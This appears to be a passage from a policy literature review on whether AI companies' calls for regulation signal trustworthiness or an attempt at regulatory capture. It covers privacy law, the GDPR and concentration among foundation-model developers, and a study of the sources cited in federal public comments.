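None of this research tests a call for regulation, in which a company says that its own restraint is not enough. No published experiment seems to examine how voters or officials judge a company that asks for binding rules on itself. This is a serious gap because people arguing about OpenAI and Anthropic often assume that such requests win trust or that they should arouse suspicion.

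The experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could show legislative staff the same AI bill and tell each person, at random, that a leading developer opposed it, that the developer supported it, or that the developer supported it even though it would lose more than its competitors. Researchers would then ask how much staff liked the bill. Staff might like it better because the company's support reassures them about the cost, as BP's may have done in Washington State. To measure authority, researchers would also have to ask whether staff would adopt the company's recommended safety threshold without being able to check it.

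### Whether rules protect established companies

People distrust these requests largely because they believe regulation helps companies that are already large. Dickinson makes this case with California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass a law to head it off. They relied partly on wording and advice from lobbyists and people in the industry, who softened the requirements. The state attorney general's office expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs. When a new agency began to write detailed rules, large technology companies commented on its drafts, paid for white papers and hired former officials.

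Dickinson accepts that the law expanded people's rights and that everyone involved may have acted in good faith. He has good evidence of how large companies influenced the text, but weaker evidence of the law's effects, because an official forecast of unequal costs does not show that small companies closed or that large ones gained customers.

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, is a better place to look for such effects because it applied to a whole continent. Dickinson cites several economic studies, including one on a "lost generation" of apps, to argue that the law's limits on data sharing harmed innovation. But fewer new apps don't necessarily mean a more concentrated market. If most of the missing apps would have had few users, their absence would hardly change the leading companies' market share.

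To find out whether the GDPR increased concentration, researchers need to compare Europe with a market where the law did not apply. Suppose the largest advertising company's share rose from 40 to 46 per cent in Europe after the GDPR, and from 40 to 44 per cent in a similar market elsewhere. The law could then explain only about two of the six points, because the company gained four points without it. Even a gain caused by the law would not show that the company had wanted it, and Facebook at first did not.

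The same difficulty will arise with AI. If only three frontier developers remain in 2030, that alone will not prove that a licensing or auditing law drove out the others. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards concentration even without regulation. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little, so the largest developers have the lowest average costs. Vipra and Korinek warned that concentration could itself lead to regulatory capture, but added that developers under less competitive pressure might spend more on safety.

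Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that, contrary to what critics claim, technology companies in recent decades have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory barriers against their competitors. If he is right, people who saw Altman's licensing proposal as a familiar tactic for blocking competitors were relying on a pattern that was very rare in his industry.

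Ball supports this with a single footnote, which cites an article on how Amazon grew by working around existing antitrust law. The article shows a large company exploiting old rules, but it does not measure how often such companies asked for new ones. Facebook's proposal on Section 230 is at least a partial counterexample, since critics thought it would burden smaller websites. But the large technology companies did not ask for California's privacy law. They tried to soften it once it was coming, which fits both Ball's description and Meckling's idea of hedging.

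Ball agrees that regulated companies often influence rules in subtle ways, and that officials find it hard not to defer to companies that know far more than they do, so his claim is narrower than it may seem. He also expects a central AI regulator to face pressure from other groups, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who could ask for limits on AI products that compete with them. This is a sensible warning, and it means that a strict AI rule is not necessarily the work of AI companies. But Ball uses it to argue for his own alternative, in which government-authorised private bodies would certify developers, who would get protection from some lawsuits in exchange. Developers would choose whether to take part and which body to use, so these bodies would also have reason to defer to them.

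### What companies tell regulators about AI

Research on AI policy has mostly described how companies could capture regulators, and has much less often measured whether they do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier examples. One is a 2024 interview study by Wei and colleagues, cited for the concern that regulators depend on technical expertise that the regulated companies are often best placed to produce. Interviews are a good way to learn what people close to policy have noticed, but they cannot show how often companies succeed in capturing regulators. The study also predates the state AI laws of 2025 and 2026, so it is now mainly useful as a record of earlier concerns.

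The other example is a 2025 paper by Yew and Judge, who argue that companies can use technical claims about safety to steer governments away from independent oversight and towards voluntary standards that favour the companies. OpenAI's proposal of March 2025, which offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws, is close to what they describe. Anthropic, however, used safety arguments in its June 2026 framework to ask for compulsory outside evaluation. Their argument therefore has to be checked against each proposal.

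American agencies often ask for written comments before they issue rules or guidance, and anyone can reply. Critics have suggested that companies use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material that only the companies can interpret, which scholars call information capture. Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 AI-related requests from ten federal agencies. After removing duplicates, mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each one cited, and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand.

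Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. In a comment of average length, a business cited about four sources and a university nearly ten. Government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations about two-thirds more. Businesses cited mostly websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

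This counts against the simplest version of information capture, but not against capture in general. A company can leave the documented argument to its trade association, and the associations did cite more laws and government documents than the businesses. The researchers could not say what the cited websites contained, and some may have been technical reports, which AI companies often publish on their own sites. The business category also covers every kind of company that commented, not only AI developers, so the averages are little guide to OpenAI or Anthropic.

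Just over half of the 779 organisations in this part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all such citations. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. About 16 per cent of the research papers that businesses cited came from their own organisation, compared with 40 per cent for universities. Given these figures, it is odd that the researchers write in their discussion that businesses refer most often to their own research. However, 64 per cent of the papers that businesses cited from their own organisation had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

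Tran and colleagues go further than their data allow when they describe civil society groups as honest brokers, who widen a regulator's choices, and businesses as advocates for one option. They did not examine what any comment argued or how it used its sources. A civil society group can cite forty papers that all support one conclusion, and a company can change an official's mind by accurately reporting one test result.

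They also could not measure whether regulators followed the advice, since many of the requests have not yet led to a rule. Other research they describe is mixed. A survey of 115 former EPA regulators found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and work by Yackee and others found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. But when Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials do this so they can show a court that they considered the objections.

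A company's name in the official explanation of a rule is therefore poor evidence that regulators deferred to the company. The public record also omits much of companies' influence. For example, a collection of public comments would not include Altman's dinner with members of Congress in 2023 or Anthropic's confidential draft bill.
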